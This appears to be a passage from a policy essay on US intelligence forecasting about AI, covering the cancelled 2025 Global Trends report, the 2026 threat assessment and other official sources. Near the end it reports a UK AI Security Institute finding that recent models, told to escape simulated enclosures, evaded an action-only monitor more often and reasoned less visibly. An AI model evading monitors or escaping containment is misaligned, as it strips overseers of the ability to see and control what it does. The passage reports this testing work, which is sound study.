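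The odds of transformative AI also can't be calculated the way the odds of a pandemic can, because there are no past cases to count. An old rule of thumb covers events that have never happened: after *n* years without the event, the chance that it comes in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For transformative AI between 2021 and 2040, *m* is 19. Counting from 1956, when researchers named the field, *n* is 65 and the chance is 22 percent. Counting from 2012, when the current boom in machine learning began, *n* is 9 and the chance is 66 percent. The rule gives no basis for choosing the starting year. Global Trends left out odds of a pandemic that could have been worked out from a list of dates, whereas any odds it gave on AI would have been mostly a matter of judgment.

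## The cancelled 2025 Global Trends report

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by nearly half. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group and cancelled its draft of the eighth Global Trends report, which would have been the first since ChatGPT appeared.

Few people noticed the cancellation at first. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* dealt mostly with the closure of centres that tracked foreign influence, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The New York Times ran a story about the report on 26 September, headlined "Gabbard Ends Intelligence Report on Future Threats to U.S.", which the blog Diana's Wednesday reprints. Employees whose posts Gabbard had cut were due to work their last day on 23 September, according to a staff letter that NOTUS describes.

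### The Director's case

ODNI alleged that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for", which was long-range forecasting, and that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it for partisan ends. Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and concluded that its authors broke the standards of analytic tradecraft to spread a political agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

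Saving money seems to have mattered little. ODNI estimated that four other closures and mergers would each save between $7 million and $40 million a year, but gave no figure for this one.

The second charge reflects a reasonable worry. People who write about the distant future choose which dangers to discuss, and events won't correct them for years, so their own outlook can shape the report a great deal. A conservative reader of the 2021 edition's famine scenario, with its victorious Green parties and new era of cooperation, could fairly suspect that the writers were describing what they hoped for.

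An essay in Responsible Statecraft, written when Gabbard was seeking confirmation, defends her distrust of the agencies on other grounds. It argues that coordination between agencies catches basic errors but is a poor way to anticipate sudden changes. Its examples of mistaken consensus include judgments about Iraq's weapons and the belief that membership of the World Trade Organization would liberalise China. This is a good argument for more work outside the consensus. Global Trends was already work of that kind, because it did not need the agencies' agreement, so the argument is a poor reason to close the group.

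ODNI has published neither the draft nor its review. It did not say which standards the authors had broken, or quote an offending sentence. The standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so a forecast does not breach them just by running counter to the president's priorities. It would if it were shaped to discredit his policies, but nobody can check that without the text.

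Gabbard's reviewers could have been right that the draft fell short of tradecraft standards even if they were wrong about its motive. The 2021 edition presented five scenarios without the likelihoods and warning signs that the standards call for. If the 2025 edition used the same method, a strict reader could have faulted it for those omissions without finding any political bias. The norm against giving probabilities may therefore have made the report easier to attack.

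### The critics' case

Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, wrote in The National Interest that the accusations "sound nonsensical" to anyone who knows the earlier editions. He thought that, apart from narrow technical reports on subjects such as the range of a foreign artillery piece, the agencies probably produce nothing more detached from current policy debates than Global Trends. It looks many years ahead and identifies problems instead of proposing solutions.

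Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. He called the attack on its authors "basically offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, which summarises the Times story. Neither man is neutral, since Pillar spent his career in the agencies and the authors did much of their work while Sullivan was in the White House.

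A forecast can be awkward for an existing policy even though, as Pillar rightly says, the reports do not recommend policies. For example, an administration that promotes fossil fuels would rather not publish a forecast that a warming climate will destabilise poor countries. According to former officials who spoke to the Times, the draft's subject was itself unwelcome for this reason. ODNI instead faulted the way the authors had handled the subject.

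The public knows almost nothing else about the draft's contents. No one appears to have released the text, a list of its scenarios or a description of its technology chapter, so outsiders cannot judge how the draft treated AI. It may have given transformative AI its own scenario, or only listed AI among other technologies, as the 2021 report did. Neither ODNI nor the former officials cited AI as a reason for the cancellation.

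Three critics did mention AI. Erin Sikorsky, who directs the Center for Climate and Security, wrote with Josh Busby and Greg Pollack in *Foreign Policy* that destroying the government's capacity to analyse future trends in climate change, AI or public health endangers national security. Sikorsky (2026) quotes the passage in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*. Their argument is stronger for climate, on which the agencies had published a detailed estimate, than for AI, on which the 2021 edition had given officials little to use. But the government also lost the people who might have analysed AI better in the next edition.

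### Less climate, less long-range research

Five months before the cancellation, Gabbard presented an annual threat assessment that did not mention climate change. Senator Angus King pointed out that all 11 previous reports had covered it and asked, "Has global climate change been solved?" Gabbard answered that she had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats". She said she had not told the agencies to avoid the subject, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*.

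The 2026 assessment was similar. Sikorsky found one sentence linking extreme weather to migration, and a section that described the Arctic as becoming more "accessible" without explaining why. Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy.

The assessment deals mainly with the next year, which is a reason to leave out a slow danger such as climate change, but that can't have been the only test, because ODNI gave quantum computing its own section. In the 2019 assessment, under the same president, the agencies warned that climate change was likely to fuel "competition for resources, economic distress, and social discontent". The analytic standards were the same in both years, so they do not explain why the warning had disappeared by 2025.

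Sikorsky told Axios that she feared a "chilling effect", in which officers learn that some warnings are unwelcome and stop writing them. Curlee (2026) similarly argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the agencies are learning to keep silent from firings and revoked security clearances. The day before the August announcement, Gabbard had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. A chilling effect is hard to prove, because an analyst who decides not to write something leaves no record, and because the published assessment would look the same if Gabbard had simply ranked the threats differently, as she said she did.

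The August reorganisation also changed what the agencies would study and whom they would ask:

- **Research.** Gabbard told IARPA, the research agency that had paid for the forecasting tournaments, to work on "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant.
- **Outside advice.** She closed the External Research Council, which the NIC's former leaders had set up in late 2024. ODNI called its members "politically appointed partisans". NOTUS described it as a panel responsible for independent analysis.
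- **Health.** She broke up the centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity. ODNI declared that acting on global health issues "falls well outside" its core mission, though a pandemic was the danger that Global Trends had foreseen best.

The instruction to IARPA has some merit, because a research agency can easily fund work that nobody adopts, and the agencies' own prediction market lost its sponsor after years of work. But officials who must show that a project solves a present problem will struggle to justify research on a danger that has not yet appeared. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2027 bill would push IARPA partly in the other direction by ordering research on how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation, and on what might happen when an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.

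### Who would judge the standards

Section 603 of the same bill, now before the U.S. Congress, would legally require any analytic product that an agency publishes using "multiple types of intelligence" to meet the analytic standards in ICD 203. Global Trends relies heavily on public sources and conversations with outsiders, so lawyers could argue about whether the requirement covers it.

If it does, the section would improve the report in some ways. Most products of 300 words or more would need a part explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, and how their main judgments differ from earlier ones. A new edition would have to explain how its view of AI had changed since 2021 and list signs that each alternative was becoming more or less likely. However, a Director who disliked the report could cite a missing estimate of likelihood as a breach of statute, not just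 of a directive.

The Director and the heads of the agencies would judge compliance. Each would devise measures of how well their own organisation follows the standards, use them to evaluate staff, and inform Congress of the results. The Director could also still change the likelihood terms analysts use, because the bill requires those "defined in Intelligence Community Directive 203", which the Director can rewrite.

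Under these rules Gabbard's office would still have judged the 2025 draft, and its handling of the NIC's Venezuela assessment gives some reason to doubt that judgment. In April 2025, before the NIC issued the assessment, Gabbard's acting chief of staff sent an email asking for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* says that, if the email was reported accurately, its link to the political interests of Gabbard and the president would probably be a "huge red flag" for intelligence professionals. Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025) reports that the NIC issued its finding anyway, Gabbard dismissed the NIC's two leaders, and her office added new layers of approval for assessments.

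In the spring, her office described those dismissals as part of ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. In August, it said she had removed the NIC's former leaders for leaking classified information to reporters. Both reasons could be true, but the shift makes it harder to trust the office's unexplained verdict on the draft.

In 2025, ICD 203 already banned shaping analysis to advocate a policy. Gabbard could cite that ban against Global Trends, and her critics could cite it against her chief of staff, but it did not settle either dispute. As Just Security observed, the Director's office tightened its control over analysis without any change in the law.

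Someone outside the Director's chain of command would be a better judge. The House committee's version of the bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general new authorities, according to Federal News Network, though the president can remove an inspector general. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes another possibility, an annual survey asking each agency's staff whether its analysis is objective. A survey might reveal a general problem if frightened people answered honestly, but it could not settle an argument about one draft.

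Congress could settle such an argument more directly by requiring any Director who rejects a finished report to send the draft to the intelligence committees, and to mark each passage that broke a standard and name that standard. Section 603 has no such requirement. It regulates what the agencies publish and does not cover decisions not to publish.

### A report that needs consent

A drafting norm usually weakens particular passages, and authors can sometimes work around it, as Mathew Burrows did when he slipped "multipolarity" into the 2008 edition. But a Director who withholds consent blocks the whole report, including the parts nobody objected to.

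This makes a report that covers every subject at once unusually vulnerable to cancellation. If a report has ten chapters, and each has an independent one in ten chance of offending a new administration badly enough to stop publication, the whole report has only about a 35 percent chance of appearing (0.9¹⁰). Published separately, each chapter would have a 90 percent chance. In the combined report, a chapter on AI that offended no one would usually go unpublished because of another chapter.

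The timing of the 2025 edition also made it easier to suppress. The NIC had published the 2008, 2012 and 2017 editions between the presidential election and the inauguration, although Straight Arrow News describes Global Trends as a report for the first months of a new administration. Only the 2021 edition came out under a president who had just taken office. The 2025 draft was still unpublished seven months into President Trump's second term. If the NIC had released it by mid-January, Gabbard could have disowned it but not suppressed it. On the older timetable, however, incoming officials may dismiss the report as their predecessors' work.

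A legal duty to publish would offer more protection. An act for the 2021 fiscal year requires the annual threat assessment, and Gabbard delivered it in both years. Global Trends had no comparable requirement. Senator Michael Bennet, who wants a recurring assessment of Israeli activities in the West Bank, argues in the committee's report that Congress has constitutional authority to direct intelligence production. Congress could use the same authority to order a long-range report. The disappearance of climate from the threat assessment suggests that Congress would also have to list the subjects the report must cover.

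Political control explains why no edition appeared in 2025, but it explains little about how the NIC treated AI before then. The NIC published all seven earlier editions, including the 2021 edition, which had no scenario about AI.

### No successor by December 2026

ODNI does not appear to have announced a replacement for either the report or the group as of early December 2026. Gabbard left in June, and Bill Pulte served as acting Director until Jay Clayton took over in August. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, reports that Clayton wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions. He has disbanded Gabbard's declassification team and scrapped a plan for a private dining room. Reviving Global Trends would suit that aim, but Palmer does not list it among Clayton's changes.

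Clayton would have trouble staffing it. The NIC is short of analysts, and the CIA has been reluctant to lend it people, according to Intelligence Online's *le DNI Jay Clayton peine à trouver des analystes* (2026). The consultations for the 2021 edition took three years. At that pace, a team that started in January 2027 would finish in about 2030, nine years after the last edition.

In October Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A warning about AI from the NIC would therefore go straight to someone able to act on it. But Sherman Kent wanted to keep analysis separate from policy, and Clayton is now responsible for both. If the NIC concluded that the administration's AI policy was dangerous, he would decide whether to publish a criticism of his own work.

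## What the agencies said in public about AI in 2026

On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard presented the annual threat assessment, the intelligence community's main public statement on AI that year. Its AI section is about a page long. Gabbard had closed the Strategic Futures Group the previous summer, so no recent long-range report covered what the section left out.

### One page on AI

The assessment deals "primarily" with the next year, and most of the AI page is about competition between states. ODNI wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, which other powers' progress is challenging. China is the strongest competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030, using its large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. ODNI discussed AI's abilities mainly in terms of how armies and spies can use them to choose targets, design weapons or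 make sense of huge datasets.

The agencies discussed human control in two sentences. In one, they called it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In the other, they wrote that military and intelligence applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. They didn't explain how people might lose control, or of which machines, so readers could interpret the warning differently, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with the phrase "serious possibility". An official in charge of drones could read the sentence about autonomy as advice to keep a human operator involved. Someone worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could read it as a warning about that.

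The AI section does not mention artificial general intelligence, the use of AI to do AI research, or any American company. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that disinformation was missing too. The AI section also uses none of the likelihood terms from ODNI's table, although "probably" and "almost certainly" are common elsewhere in the document. The section on cyberattacks does not mention AI. The agencies described generative AI as producing text, images, video and audio. That description fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents of 2026, which could work on a programming task for hours.

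The one-year horizon explains these gaps poorly, because the agencies looked further ahead on other subjects:

| | Missiles that can strike the United States | A quantum computer that can break today's encryption | AI that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the event | Yes | Yes, though nobody has built one | Only as something to prevent |
| Gives odds or timing | From over 3,000 missiles now to over 16,000 by 2035 | Timing "unclear", with reasons | No |
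| Lists signs to watch for | In part: weapons tests and space launchers | In part: the engineering problems still to solve | No |
| Reaches someone able to act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agencies described what a quantum computer able to break encryption would do to financial, medical and government secrets, and admitted that they could not say when one would be built. They could have written a similar paragraph about AI that does AI research in perhaps 150 words.

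Gabbard delivered the assessment to senators in person, so it did reach people able to act. The NIC also offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting". Officials may therefore have received a much fuller account of AI than the published page gives.

At least some readers approved of the emphasis on rivals. A review in The National Interest (2026) gave "a strong grade" to the coverage of cyber threats and of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticized the hedging about how a Taiwan crisis would most likely unfold.

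### What was public in March, and what followed

One of the clearest measures of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, a research group that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

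Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At either rate, the horizon was somewhere between seven and ten hours when the agencies stopped taking in new information on 14 March 2026. This interpolation is rough because METR changed the tasks. But METR had been publishing the measure for a year by then, so the agencies could have cited the trend without using classified information.

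In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the AI research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models.

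OpenAI published the March figure eight months later, so the agencies could not have seen it in March, but they could have read about the company's plans. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal.

By November the defence press was covering the subject. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told Defense One readers that AI was speeding up research, potentially in a runaway loop, and that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Those experts may be wrong, as many AI forecasters have been, but the threat assessment's one-year horizon includes the first ten weeks of 2027, so it no longer completely excludes the subject.

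A fast trend is also a problem for any annual report. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between one assessment and the next. An accurate description of the models available in March can mislead someone who reads it in December.

### The cyber agencies' warning in June

On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued a much blunter statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote that the most advanced models would probably exceed the industry's own expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The American signatories were David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cyber security directorate, and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks.

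Six agencies in five countries agreed on that sentence, so consensus drafting can produce bold wording. It may have helped that these agencies defend networks and so can tell people what to do. They gave five practical recommendations, including installing security updates faster and disconnecting systems that don't need to be online. An NIC analyst who followed Kent's ideal would have left out the advice.

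The warning is still hard to score because the agencies didn't define what would happen within months or give odds. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. That forecast can be checked, but the agencies' own text is vaguer. CyberScoop also noted that they cited no secret source for the timeline. The agencies were writing for company boards and executives, who can protect their own networks but don't decide how fast anyone builds AI.

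The statement came three months after an assessment whose cyber section left AI out. The agencies may have learned something in the spring, or network defenders may have been ready to publish what threat assessment writers were not. Nobody involved has explained the difference. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", which is a good reason not to rely on an annual assessment.

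### The House committee and the "failure of imagination"

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the attacks had revealed a failure of imagination. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, applied the phrase to AI in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. He said that before 2001 the government had been unable to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories". He argued that AI is a similar challenge because it is advancing faster than institutions are adapting and "the most important data points come from outside government".

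The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, published on 31 August 2026, quoted him at length. It then fitted AI into an existing category. Its recommendation on the "Black Swan" risks of AI is mostly about terrorists and other rogue actors who might use advanced models to help them build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The recommendation doesn't consider AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

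A review of 9/11 would naturally emphasize terrorism, and an AI-assisted biological attack could be a catastrophe, but the committee proposed little. It wrote that there was "no single approach", asked the agencies and policymakers to consider carefully how to prevent misuse, and urged the agencies to adopt AI faster themselves. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* called it "a mystery" what specific measure might prevent an AI disaster.

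Much of the July hearing was about China. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials urged the agencies to do more to protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and that Buchanan criticised the administration for easing restrictions on chip exports. These are sensible subjects for an intelligence committee, but they treat AI mainly as something that rivals might steal or copy, much as the March assessment did.

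The original commission wanted the agencies to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The House Intelligence Committee repeated that advice and mentioned lists of warning signs and exercises that challenge accepted views. None of its 20 recommendations would restore an office for long-range analysis. One recommendation, that the agencies exchange more information with private companies, including technology firms, might help because it would give analysts some of the data that Buchanan said they lacked.

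"Failure of imagination" may also be only part of the lesson of 2001. According to Gizmodo's account of the commission's findings, American agents tracked two of the future hijackers, lost them, and then missed four opportunities to resume the search. Following them did not require much imagination, and by March 2026 an analyst who knew where to look could similarly identify the trend in AI's abilities by following up published facts.

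### An argument from silence

The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the agencies left out superintelligence because they have better judgment than the people who talk about it. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), published on 14 September, quotes three passages from the March assessment and presents them as the 18 agencies' complete account of AI's dangers. Klippenstein points out that the passages contain nothing about extinction, superintelligence or a revolt by machines. He thinks the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and that they are basically right.

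His best point is that AI companies gain attention from dramatic warnings, and that some might gain from licensing rules only large firms could afford. Some of their opponents have commercial interests too, because they promote models that anyone can download. The intelligence agencies have often exaggerated threats, so it deserves some weight when even they decline to sound an alarm.

He also cites studies by RAND, whose researchers have long worked on nuclear war. They compared AI to a source of "entropy and chaos" in problems that people already face. Another study examined three ways AI might cause human extinction (engineered diseases, nuclear war and deliberate changes to the climate) and, by his account, found major constraints on all of them. These studies are better evidence than the agencies' silence because the researchers examined the question and published their reasoning.

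Klippenstein's description of the assessment is less accurate. Two of his three quotations are about human control and AI autonomy, and neither describes simply an older threat made larger. He also overlooked ODNI's sentence saying that AI and quantum technology "open up new risks" requiring "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". The NSA, one of his 18 agencies, had signed the Five Eyes statement in June, but that statement supports his broader claim because it is about faster and cheaper hacking.

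Klippenstein's inference from silence depends on what the agencies would have published if they had been worried. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance that the agencies privately consider superintelligence a serious near-term danger. The reader thinks that worried agencies would omit it from a public assessment 70 percent of the time, and that unworried ones would omit it 95 percent of the time. The omission should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 16 percent. If worried agencies would have omitted it just 10 percent of the time, which is roughly what his argument requires, the estimate should fall below 3 percent.

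The agencies' past conduct suggests that they sometimes stop reporting on a subject even though it still matters. The House committee recalled that after terrorists bombed the warship USS Cole in 2000, CIA analysts stopped distributing written reports on who was responsible because they presumed that the government did not want such reports circulating. The agencies also dropped climate change from the threat assessment in 2025, although it was still dangerous.

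Still, scope may not fully explain why the agencies left out superintelligence. They projected missile numbers to 2035 and described a quantum computer that does not exist, so they could have mentioned superintelligence too. Their choices would make sense if they include distant or hypothetical dangers when a foreign government is behind them. That would cover missiles and code-breaking computers but not an accident at an American AI company, which the custom against assessing domestic affairs would also make awkward to discuss. Other explanations are possible, including that the agencies considered superintelligence too unlikely to mention.

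If the agencies thought superintelligence was very unlikely within a year, ODNI could have said so, using the standard term "very unlikely," and explained why. Klippenstein could then have quoted that judgment, and later analysts could have revised it. In 2021, the NIC had at least called runaway AI "low-probability," though that term was vague.

People with intelligence experience do express concern about AI when they speak for themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. About a fifth of the respondents had worked in the intelligence community, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The sample was small, and the survey had support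 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about dangers from AI. The survey doesn't measure what serving analysts think, but it makes it harder to assume that people with their background are unconcerned.

### How else officials learned about AI

Officials in 2026 could get news of AI from sources other than the NIC. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several bodies, including the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 60 days to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that a classified testing process would determine which models the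 framework covers.

An NSA official with access to an unreleased model can measure what it does, which is much better evidence than a forecast, but the access comes late. The order calls for access about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. A month may be enough to fix some software weaknesses that the model can exploit, but it is too short to train a workforce or negotiate with China, which require strategic warning years ahead.

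Testing institutes can also be more specific about human control than the agencies were in March. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When its testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Officials can ask a company to fix a problem like that, or delay a deployment because of it, but the agencies' sentence about keeping control of "the machines" doesn't identify a problem they could act on.

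The companies also had direct access to the president. In late September Trump received the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director among the force's members. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

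Trump described the group's subject as something "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". That is roughly the definition of transformative AI, so a president was publicly entertaining the idea. But Trump had been trying to rename AI "super intelligence", so the group's name isn't evidence that he expects machines to surpass people. He said its purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. DiMolfetta reported that Clayton's new duties also include domestic technology and economic policy, though the analysts who work for him still avoid domestic politics.

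Companies and testers can judge the abilities of current models faster than the NIC could, and forecasters outside government revise their predicted dates several times a year. An NIC report issued every four years would add little on either subject, even if the analysts were very good.

These other sources have weaknesses that a long-range report could partly make up for. Disclosure is voluntary, so companies choose what to reveal, and they have an interest in how the government responds. Klippenstein's suspicion of their motives is a good reason to want an assessment from someone who isn't selling anything. Testers study existing models, usually focusing on what those models can do rather than how an army, a tax system or a rival government will change once thousands of organisations use them.

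If METR's trend continued for another year, the 27-hour horizon would become about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. A testing institute could check whether that had happened, but others would have to work out whether China would try to sabotage the leading laboratories, or what allies without such systems would ask of Washington. The NIC has specialists in those questions, and they could start from several possible rates of AI progress without having to predict which was right.
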